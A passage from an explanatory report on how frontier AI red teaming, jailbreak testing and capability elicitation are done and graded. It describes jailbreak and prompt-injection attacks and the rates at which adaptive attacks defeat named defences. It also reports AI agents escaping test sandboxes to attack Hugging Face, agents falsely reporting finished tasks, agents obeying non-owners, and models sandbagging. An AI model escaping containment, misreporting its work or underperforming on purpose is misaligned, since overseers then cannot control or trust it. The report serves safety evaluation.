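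The indicator covers both checking that the company reported its tests accurately and judging whether the tests were any good. The institute's staff also look at the reviewers' credentials and conflicts of interest, their access to data and logs, their right to repeat or extend the tests, and whether they can publish without redactions.

A company designs its own tests and decides what to publish about them, so it has an incentive to choose lenient conditions or play down an alarming result. Such a review would address this weakness, which outside testing only partly fixes because outsiders who get a few weeks with the model cannot redo everything. The problem is worst in biology, where companies may have good reasons to withhold details that could help an attacker. A reviewer with confidential access could see those details and vouch for the result.

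The grading sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. In its summary of findings, the institute writes more cautiously that "almost no company" obtains a genuinely independent review, but it does not name an exception. A company may have had a review without disclosing it, though one that had paid for a favourable review would have every reason to publicise it.

Some planned audits have a different purpose from what the indicator describes. Anthropic promises in its framework to have a third-party review roughly once a year, and an Illinois law will require large developers to hire auditors starting in 2028. Both would mainly check whether a company followed its own rules, so a company whose rules call for weak tests could pass by carrying them out. Anthropic also promises outside review of the reasoning in some of its risk reports. This is much closer to what the indicator describes,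 but it applies only to highly capable models and when Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

### Red teaming in the Safety Frameworks domain

Red teaming also counts toward the Safety Frameworks domain, which makes up another sixth of the overall score. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this domain, but the institute's own panel assigns the grades. Open-ended red teaming again comes under risk identification.

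The panel gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, the highest grade in this domain. Yet according to the grading sheet, Anthropic specifies no way of finding new kinds of risk before release. SaferAI gave an older version of the framework 0% on this point, which lowered its total score by 5 points out of 100. The index has no fixed weights, so nobody can calculate how much the omission lowered Anthropic's grade, or whether it did.

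### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

Like AI Lab Watch, and unlike SaferAI, the index places Meta well below Google DeepMind.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks | C | C- |
| AI Safety Index, Risk Assessment | C+ | D+ |

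The raters disagree mostly because they count different things besides frameworks. The index, for example, also marks Meta down for its treatment of whistleblowers, which is not evidence about its red teaming.

But the index's panel put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta on frameworks too, using SaferAI's own indicators. The panel read newer documents, since both companies had updated their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI's cut-off. It praised Meta's threat modelling but called its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and reviewers could count that gap more heavily than SaferAI's fixed weights allow. AI Lab Watch also predates Meta's current framework, as it was last updated in September 2025.

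The Risk Assessment grades are the most relevant to red teaming, and Google DeepMind is a full grade point ahead of Meta on them. The grading sheets do not make the reason obvious. They list eight outside organisations that worked on Meta's Muse Spark and only three that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Google DeepMind tested its model's ability to manipulate people, which Meta did not, and testing by many organisations can still be shallow. The reviewers may well have been right, but their published comments are too brief for anyone to check.

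### What the index cannot check

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral said nothing, and all four received an F. The institute adds that the Chinese companies' shortage of voluntary commitments may partly reflect a different regulatory system.

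One survey answer shows how an unverified claim can become part of the evidence. The institute asked whether companies had released the same version of the model that underwent final safety testing. Google DeepMind selected the answer that it had changed the model afterwards but had documented all the changes. It added that the changes were very minor and that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them, though the company publishes fuller reports for models it considers new flagships. The grading sheet repeats the selected answer but omits the qualification.

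The institute also describes Meta's bug bounty in two conflicting ways. It lists bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors" among Meta's achievements, but its grading sheet describes the programme as "restricted to privacy or security issues", such as extracting a model's training data. Under that restriction, someone who got Muse Spark to answer the virus question probably couldn't claim a bounty. The grading sheet is the safer guide because it links to Meta's own rules, unless the list refers to another programme that the institute does not name. The difference matters because this indicator is mainly about flaws in a model's behaviour.

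The index also has smaller errors. The institute writes that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside testing came before or after broad internal use, but Meta disclosed this too. The survey appendix appears to print Google DeepMind's answer about model versions in OpenAI's column as well. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C in the institute's table and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but a C+ in the institute's text. These errors don't discredit the index, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of one grade step.

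The index may also suit some companies better than others. Mistral and DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Such developers could object that the indicator for external testing counts only tests done before release, even though outsiders can examine an open-weight model afterwards without asking permission or signing a confidentiality agreement. A bug bounty is also less useful to a company that cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

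This objection has some merit, but it does not explain the failing grades. An open-weight developer can test its model before release as easily as anyone else, and has more reason to, because it cannot withdraw the model later. OpenAI reports in its survey answers that it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on biological and cyber tasks to estimate the worst harm that misuse could cause, and that it published the results. The institute found no tests for dangerous capabilities, no outside testers and no bug bounty for Mistral Large 3.

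## Searching for unknown risks as well as listed ones

A company can attack a model thousands of times before release and still look for only a few kinds of danger. The breadth of a red-teaming exercise is the range of harms, users, languages, tools and settings it covers. A tester who types a question about a virus in English into a chat window covers only one combination of these. The model may answer differently when a hospital worker asks something similar in Portuguese, through an assistant that can search files and send email.

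No red team can try everything. Ten harms, four kinds of user, 20 languages, five sets of tools and five settings make 20,000 combinations, and each would need many attempts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting from the damage a system could do where people use it, and skipping attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. If a small model cannot read encoded text, testers don't need to check whether it follows malicious instructions hidden that way. Microsoft's team also tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, although Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English. It is still unclear whether this holds for languages with far less text online.

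It is harder to decide how far to restrict testers to harms the company already has in mind. Testing against a fixed list covers harms the company has named beforehand, while open-ended red teaming requires testers to discover the harms themselves. Someone trying to extract the virus answer is testing for a listed harm, even if they invent a new trick to do it. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied this distinction to one company's framework, which described experts testing for "speculative risks that may or may not be present". The paper did not count this as open-ended because the experts tested only within set categories, such as biased or disallowed outputs.

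### The argument for open-ended search

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. New capabilities can bring harms that nobody has listed.
2. A fixed test finds only what its designers built it to find.
3. So a company that runs only fixed tests cannot claim to know its model's risks.

There is good evidence that new capabilities bring new harms. When language models became more persuasive than older chatbots, Microsoft's red team asked how a criminal could use one. The testers bypassed a model's safeguards and connected the model to speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

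A more serious case came in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) got out of their isolated test environments and set up an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The risk was already partly known, since Majumdar and colleagues had urged red teams a year earlier to look for weaknesses that appear only when several agents coordinate. But their warning was general, and putting a list of dangerous questions to one model at a time would not have revealed the problem.

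Someone who reads the transcripts of a fixed test, and not just the score, may notice a failure the test wasn't designed to catch. But when an automated grader scores thousands of attacks, often nobody reads the transcripts.

Companies can also learn about unlisted risks from incidents after release, but Ziosi and colleagues explain why this is a poor substitute for looking for them beforehand. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attract public attention, and past incidents may not resemble future ones. People may also have been hurt before an incident is recorded. Ziosi and colleagues also cite a warning that lists of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness.

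Open-ended search is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient. A company whose testers searched freely and found nothing new still cannot be sure it knows all its model's risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for open-ended testing, but companies appear to promise it rarely, judging by SaferAI's near-zero scores.

### Ten thousand attacks or twenty experts

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models. One runs 10,000 attacks, all attempts to get help with biological weapons. The other recruits 20 people, including a virologist, a fraud investigator, a nurse, a teacher and some security researchers. It gives them the model and its tools for a month, with no list of risks, and asks them to find out what could go wrong.

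The first company learns a lot about one danger. If 100 of its 10,000 attacks succeed, it can compare that 1% success rate with a threshold or with its previous model's rate. It can also see which kinds of request succeed. But it learns nothing about fraud, or about what the model might do with a user's email.

The second company ends up with a set of incidents. The fraud investigator might find that the model keeps up a false identity for an hour, and the nurse might find that it gives dangerous advice to patients who sound confident. The company won't know how often the model does these things, because the testers moved on once they had seen them. It may also learn less than its rival about biological weapons risks, since it had only one virologist.

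*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a real exercise much like the second company's. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. They reported eleven kinds of problems. One agent that was supposed to protect a secret had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. Other agents obeyed people who were not their owners, or reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A list of forbidden questions would probably not have revealed the email problem.

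Shapira and colleagues argue that this method suits "unknown unknowns" because one concrete example is often enough to show that a weakness exists. They also describe some attacks that failed, such as a request to help fake an email's sender. But their case studies do not give failure rates, and their agents had unusually free access to their own computers, so a more restricted product might do better. All 20 testers were AI researchers, and people with other expertise, such as fraud investigators, might have found different problems.

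The two exercises work best in sequence, because what the experts find can go on next year's list. If a company can run only one, the 10,000 attacks are probably the better choice for a modest update that is already close to a biological threshold, and the 20 experts are probably better for a new kind of agent.

### Stopping, scoring and the cost in experts

One objection to open-ended search is that testers can always look for one more unknown risk, whereas a fixed test ends when the last question is answered. In practice, companies set a time limit. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. A better rule would be to continue until new findings become rare, then bring in people with different backgrounds and see whether the findings pick up again.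 If they do, the first group had run out of ideas while there were still risks to find.

Ziosi and colleagues describe another partial answer from older industries, the Structured What-If Technique, in which a group asks "what if" about each of a set of prompt words such as "timing" or "amount". For the virus question, "amount" might lead someone to ask what happens if the user uploads a thousand technical papers. The group works from a finite list of words but can give any answer it thinks of. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers developed such methods for systems more predictable than frontier models.

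Open-ended search is also hard to score. A rater who counts discoveries rewards testers for trivial ones, and *STAR* notes that rewarding easily identified harms pushes red teamers toward the same familiar weaknesses. Automated measures help a little. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a novelty score for how far an attack is from known ones, but an old harm requested in unfamiliar wording could score well. For now, it seems more sensible to judge the search by its testers and the time and access they had, and to have experts assess the findings one by one.

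The most serious objection to open-ended search is that it takes experts' time away from known risks that could kill many people. Few people can judge whether an answer about growing a virus is correct and useful, and Microsoft's team found that AI judges are less reliable in such specialised fields.

Searching for unknown risks takes up expert time that could go to testing known ones, which matters less when the known risk has already been tested heavily. If 1% of 10,000 independent attacks succeed, the standard error of that rate is about 0.10 percentage points. With 5,000 attacks it is about 0.14, so halving the test loses little precision and gives the experts 5,000 fewer answers to mark. A company in that position can easily spare some of their time for the search. A company that has barely tested for biological misuse and has only one virologist should have the virologist finish that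 testing first. Other people can still begin the open-ended search, since most unlisted risks will have nothing to do with virology.

### The model and the product around it

A red team can test a model alone by sending it requests through a bare interface, or it can attack the product that customers use, including its filters, tools, stored data and other software. Majumdar and colleagues call these micro-level and macro-level red teaming, and complain that AI companies focus too much on the model.

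Testing only the AI model can miss flaws in the software around it. Microsoft's red team examined an application that used AI to process videos and found that an outdated piece of ordinary software could give an attacker access to internal resources. Testing the model alone would not have exposed the problem. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testing only the model can also overstate a risk, because an attack that extracts a harmful answer about a virus from the model may fail against a product whose filter catches it.

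Products also have users who mean no harm, though most research on attacks and defences assumes a hostile user. Microsoft's testers posed as people who had lost a relative or were thinking of hurting themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. The team argues that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to cover much more. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and give the red team questions to ask at each. For example, it should ask at inception whether the problem needs AI, and at retirement what happens to the stored data. These questions are sensible, but together they cover most of risk management, so a company could count a meeting about whether to build the product as red teaming.

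Their narrower proposal is more useful. A team should use what it learns about the product to choose which attacks to try on the model, and should re-examine the product when it finds a weakness in the model. For example, if the model will read customers' email, testers should try hiding instructions in messages. If the model follows those instructions, the company should reconsider what the assistant may do without asking.

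Testing the model alone is still useful because other businesses build products on frontier models, and the developer cannot test all of those products. A weakness in the model may carry over to many of them. But a developer that sells its own agent can test that agent, and should do so in addition to testing the model.

### How the team and its instructions change the findings

Bengio and colleagues write that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly influence the results, including which risks the team covers. They cite *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, which supports the claim about instructions better than the claim about composition.

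For *STAR*, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024. Their instructions had up to five parts: a rule to try to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The researchers planned for members of the targeted group to carry out half of the attacks on that group, and for other people to carry out the other half. They found no significant difference in how often the two sets of attackers succeeded.

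They did find a difference among the people who judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper gives 30% in its text but 39% in its table. The table also gives 41% for outsiders on both hate speech and stereotypes, which fits the 39% figure better. Of these two categories, only hate speech showed a statistically significant difference (50% against 41%). A varied team was therefore useful mainly because some members recognised failures that others would have let pass.

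*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) has people affected by stereotypes act as the attackers. In sessions of about 45 minutes, 20 participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, and they reported high effort. Such testers can find failures quickly, but these results do not show that other people would have found fewer.

*STAR* also compares its conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 study and the DEF CON event, and with conversations that real users flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. The researchers sorted a sample from each source into 20 themes. The table shows the shares for five of these themes, calculated from the paper's counts.

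| Theme | Flagged by real users | Anthropic | DEF CON | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 1% | <1% | 1% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | <1% | <1% | 0% |
| Gender and race bias | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Help with malicious acts | <1% | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Passwords and account security | 3% | <1% | 12% | <1% |

Over 40% of the conversations that users complained about fell under the first two themes, which the red teams rarely covered. Some of those complaints were probably about harmless mistakes, and *STAR*'s testers could not upload files. Even so, three large exercises with very different instructions all mostly missed the problems that bothered users.

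*STAR* concludes that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones, but its counts support this only weakly. The three largest themes account for 56% of *STAR*'s conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so the conversations from DEF CON, which gave looser instructions, were the most spread out. The three exercises also tested different models with different people. Short sessions in which volunteers or crowdworkers provoke a chatbot are also poor evidence about what experts would do with a month and no list of risks.

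One advantage of structured instructions is that they let a team deliberately test combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender. *STAR* found no significant difference between races or between genders when it considered each separately, but when it considered them together, it found that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour. Without such instructions, testers might never have collected enough conversations about each group to notice this.

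Feffer and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of how instructions are worded by using an AI attacker in place of people. They rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For instance, the broadest version named physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular way of killing. They ran 22,500 attacks on five models. The broadest and most detailed instructions produced more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, but less often when they explicitly defined the harm.

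Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". That is a fair description of most red teaming, but their experiment measured success rates, not the variety of harms found, and even its broadest instructions named a type of harm. The experiment gives companies a strong reason to publish their instructions, but it doesn't show how to word a request for risks that nobody has thought of.

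### Variety in automated red teaming

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people, but this adds breadth only if the attempts differ. In an early example of the problem from 2022, DeepMind's attacking model kept returning to the word "invisible". *OpenRT* (2026) scores many newer methods on how varied their prompts are, with a score near 0 meaning that the prompts are virtually identical. Methods in which several models cooperate, or one keeps refining its attempts, scored around 0.8, while many that rely on fixed templates scored below 0.2.

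Methods that produced more varied attacks did not consistently succeed more often. One method with a diversity score of 0.17 succeeded in 97.5% of its attacks on GPT-5.2, while a much more varied one succeeded in 11%. A company that reports only its attack success rate may therefore have tried one kind of attack thousands of times. *OpenRT* recommends varied methods for discovering weaknesses and repetitive ones for exploiting those already known.

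Varied prompts can all lead to the same harm, so some studies measure the variety of the failures. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one sophisticated attacking agent ran for three minutes and found five real attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler agents, running for a minute each, found three real attacks of two types. These numbers are small and the result may not hold elsewhere, but it shows why a count of failures can favour the narrower search.

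*X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a method that did better on both measures. It tested four AI agents connected to many online services and found 192 harmful scenarios, while two rival methods found 105 and 27. It also tested about three times as many different tools as the first rival and nearly twice as many as the second. By those ratios, the rival that found 27 scenarios tested more tools than the one that found 105, so covering more of a system does not guarantee finding more of its problems.

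*ASPIRE* (2026) offers a more exact measure. It classifies each confirmed failure by its consequence (such as stolen credentials), by the method of attack, and by where the attack entered, for example through an email or an attached file. For each classification, it then calculates how evenly the failures are spread. With K categories, and with p₁ to p_K as the share of failures in each, the normalised Shannon entropy is

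H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K.

If 100 failures fall evenly into four categories, H is 1. If 97 fall into one category and one into each of the others, H is about 0.12, even though the search reached all four. *ASPIRE* also uses the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²), which depends more on the largest categories and so shows whether the search has concentrated on a few easy attacks. This index is 0.75 in the first example and about 0.06 in the second.

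A high score is not always desirable, since a red team may have good reason to spend most of its time on the worst consequences. The larger problem is that somebody has to choose the categories beforehand, so H can reach 1 when a search covers every listed category equally and finds nothing outside the list. If an automated attacker finds a new kind of harm, the software will probably file it under an existing category, and the company will learn about it only if a person reads that case and sees that it doesn't belong there.

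## How hard the testers tried: effort, skill and elicitation

A red team can test for every kind of harm but test each one weakly. The depth of a test is how closely the testers match the strongest attacker the company should expect. For the virus question, that might be a biology graduate with several months and some money for computing. If an office worker asks the question three ways and the model refuses each time, the company has learned almost nothing about what the graduate could do.

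The EU's code of practice sets a similar standard for elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the code must draw out a model's abilities with methods that match both the people who might misuse it and the setting where customers will use it. The right depth of testing therefore varies between models. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so its testers should retrain it too, whereas someone attacking a model through a company's website can only send it messages.

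The depth of testing depends on hours, expertise, tools, the number of attempts, and the testers' willingness to change approach after an attack fails. Strength in one of these rarely makes up for weakness in another. A virologist who has never attacked a model may not get any answers to assess, and a skilled attacker who knows no biology may extract a confident answer without noticing that it is wrong.

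The number of attempts can be a misleading measure of effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that one well-known automated method uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to develop a single attack. A company that reports 10,000 queries may have made about 4% of the number used for one such attack.

When testers make too little effort, a model looks safer than it is, because a weak capability evaluation understates how dangerous the model is and a weak safeguard test overstates how well its safeguards work.

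### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation usually starts with a helpful-only version of the model. Customers never use that version, but it is a reasonable guide to what a skilled attacker would get from the version they do use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks that extracted information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give with no safeguards.

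Evaluators can then give the model more computing time. Many models reason at length before they answer, and raising the limit on this reasoning often, but not always, improves the answer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests in its Deep Think mode, which uses more computing time, than without it. Google DeepMind tested the model both ways, and if it had used only Deep Think, it would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

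Tools also improve a model's performance. A model that can search databases and run laboratory software, for example, doesn't have to recall a gene sequence from memory. Evaluators connect the model to these tools with a scaffold, software that also supplies its instructions and manages long tasks. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving its scaffold for one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with 13% of the computing budget that an unoptimised one needed, so an attacker who did the same work could spend far less to get the same results.

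Evaluators also let the model try more than once. If it solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a hacking task 5% of the time has about a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. This matters more when the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but a novice with 30 different answers to the virus question can't easily tell which is right without testing them in a laboratory. For biology, the single-attempt success rate may therefore be more realistic.

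Extra training is the most demanding form of elicitation. Evaluators train the model further on dangerous tasks to see what a well-resourced group could get it to do, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models. This may also help when a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, because training that rewards correct answers should make it harder for the model to hold back. At the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute saw only limited evidence of models deliberately underperforming outside controlled experiments.

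Even thorough elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, so outsiders may later find a technique that the model's developer never tried. A careful company therefore leaves a margin between the ability it measures and the level it considers dangerous.

### What companies disclose about elicitation

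The table condenses the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet on elicitation from summer 2026.

| Company | More computing time or repeated attempts | Tools | Model with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Extended reasoning in most biological and chemical tests; 10 trials per hacking challenge | Biology, search and research tools; a simulated browser to attack | In weapons and AI research tests |
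| OpenAI | 16 runs per hacking challenge | Computers with hacking tools; web browsers | Supplied to outside testers |
| Google DeepMind | Deep Think mode for all risks | Command-line tools and code | Not listed |
| Meta | Up to 30 attempts per hacking challenge; up to 10 answers per task in some weapons tests | Computers with hacking tools; biology software | In weapons and social engineering tests |
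| xAI | Not listed | Not listed | In tests of dangerous capabilities |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The table doesn't include the most demanding method, which is to train a model on dangerous tasks to see how much more dangerous it could become. The index's definition of elicitation includes extra training, but the grading sheet doesn't list any company as having done this with its flagship model. Much of Google's entry comes from a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, to which the newer model's documentation refers readers.

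Because the index rewards clear explanation here, a company could score well by openly describing weak testing. Such a description is still useful because outsiders can find the weaknesses in it. For example, Anthropic ran its hacking tests of Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning switched off, although it gave the model a separate tool for thinking between steps. Meta ran some sensitive tests without external tools and described the results as a lower-bound estimate. Readers can allow for these choices when they interpret the results, but they can't do the same for Mistral because it gave no such account.

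Testing with safeguards off or loosened has continued since the index's evidence cutoff in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company assessed dangerous capabilities on Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), their successors, released in November, are also one model with two levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign better than Opus 5 but slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

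In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's two newest Astra models could attack a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute cautions that these results don't describe the public versions, which have safeguards. But if the institute had left the safeguards on and the models had refused, it might have missed how much more capable they had become.

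### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A safeguard test can fall short in a similar way if testers use only fixed attacks, meaning attacks prepared in advance and left unchanged when they fail. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, looks at why an attempt failed and revises the next one. Fixed attacks are popular because they take few resources to run and make it easy to compare models.

A high block rate often describes a defence against one fixed attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter on Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is a real improvement against people who copy the technique, but much weaker evidence that the filter would stop someone who studies it and invents a different attack.

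Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much adaptation matters. They tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the original reports. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's interests.

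The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Three were automated. One used the model's internal calculations, one learned from rewards for successful attacks, and one repeatedly varied its most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled.

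| Type of defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on earlier attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 95% |

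Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company that relied on those figures would have believed it had nearly solved the problem.

People did even better than the software. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants as a group succeeded every time. The group included hundreds of people, so it had many more chances than any one of them would have had alone. Nasr and colleagues say that the human advantage holds only for now, and automated attackers may well have caught up since October 2025.

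Knowing how a defence works also helped. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Nasr and colleagues therefore want companies to give human red teamers the details of any defences. A determined attacker can often work out those details eventually, and a defence that depends on secrecy will then fail without warning.

These results don't show that a frontier company's safeguards would fail as easily. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, whereas large companies combine several. The attacks still got through, however, when the researchers stacked filters. The researchers also tested whether a defence could be broken, deliberately ignoring how much effort it would take. A safeguard that takes an expert a week to defeat would count as a failure in their study, yet it might stop nearly everyone who wants an answer to the virus question.

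### How long it takes to break a model

Anthropic has tested its constitutional classifiers, filters that examine users' requests and the model's answers, with unusually large groups of attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe a bounty programme in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version over two months. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that extracted detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the early version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

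Anthropic then built a more practical version and opened it to the public for about a week in February 2025. 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two outcomes are hard to compare because the filters, participants and rules all differed, but they do show that testers can spend a similar number of hours and either fail completely or succeed.

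The totals are also spread over many people, who spent an average of only about 16 hours each in the first exercise and 11 in the second. Hundreds of people who each spend 11 hours will try many of the same obvious ideas, while a small team with the same total can build on what it learned the week before. But a large group is more likely to include someone with an unusual idea. The averages may not reflect what most people did, since in Anthropic's 2022 exercise a small minority of workers made most of the attacks.

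The AI Security Institute measures effort by how long its experts need to succeed. By the end of 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The institute compares two systems, released six months apart, that its experts attacked with requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because the experts could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

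The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour result was on a different topic and may have involved another company's system, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards have weakened.

How long a model takes to jailbreak depends heavily on the company and the topic. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that some companies' latest models take about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Within a single model, requests outside biology are often much easier to get through, partly because companies design some filters only for biological misuse. As a result, according to the talk, a model can look very robust in its system card, yet people are posting its toxic answers online soon after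 its release. If a company publishes only its biology result, readers may be seeing the model's best result.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better protected. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The amount of work the company had put into its safeguards mattered most.

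FAR.AI, one of the outside groups that have tested OpenAI's models, measures effort in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. All four models were tested under identical conditions, which makes the comparison more informative than figures each company produces in its own way.

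Hours and dollars both measure what it takes to succeed the first time. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, and until the company fixes the weakness, the next attacker may need only minutes, as with the first of the institute's two systems.

### A thousand hours with weak methods

Suppose a company reports that its red team attacked a new model for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That is about 140 times as long as the AI Security Institute's experts needed to find one in the better protected of the two systems they tested. But if the team spent those hours on published jailbreaks with minor changes of wording, it was using fixed attacks and probably learned little after the first few days.

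One objection to counting hours is that they measure how much time went into a test, not how good it was. Counting them can even favor less skilled testers. If one team finds a jailbreak in seven hours and another needs 700 to find the same one, the slower team reports the higher total. Automation makes the problem worse, since 21 computers can log 1,000 hours of attacks in a weekend.

This objection is right about hours of unsuccessful testing, but it applies less to the AI Security Institute's figures. The institute's experts keep going until they succeed, and broadly the same team tests different models, so differences in time mostly reflect differences between safeguards. Luck still affects the times, and the team presumably improves with practice. In the company's case, nobody outside the company knows how skilled the testers were, so the 1,000 hours could reflect a strong safeguard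 or weak attackers.

Testing hours are still useful for identifying inadequate tests, although even 1,000 hours doesn't guarantee a serious one. If experts need most of a working day to break a well-protected model, a company that gave its team three hours did not test the model seriously.

The company could settle the question by testing its team as well as its model. It could give the team an older system that other experts have broken, without telling them how, and see how long they take. If the team can't break in 1,000 hours what others broke in seven, its failure against the new model is very weak evidence that the model is secure. If it succeeds within a day or two, its 1,000 fruitless hours on the new model are much stronger evidence. The check isn't perfect, because the new model might have a different kind of weakness, but it would take little work compared with the main test.

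Evaluators can check elicitation in a similar way, by recording how a model's score changes as they improve its tools and instructions. If the score was still rising when they stopped, they don't know how capable the model is. If several different improvements in a row didn't raise the score, they have better reason to think they are near the model's limit.

Anthropic reported in both of its September system cards that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring that is depends on who the testers were, how long they spent, whether they adapted their attacks to the safeguards, and what they had broken before.

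## What a clean result proves and what a found failure proves

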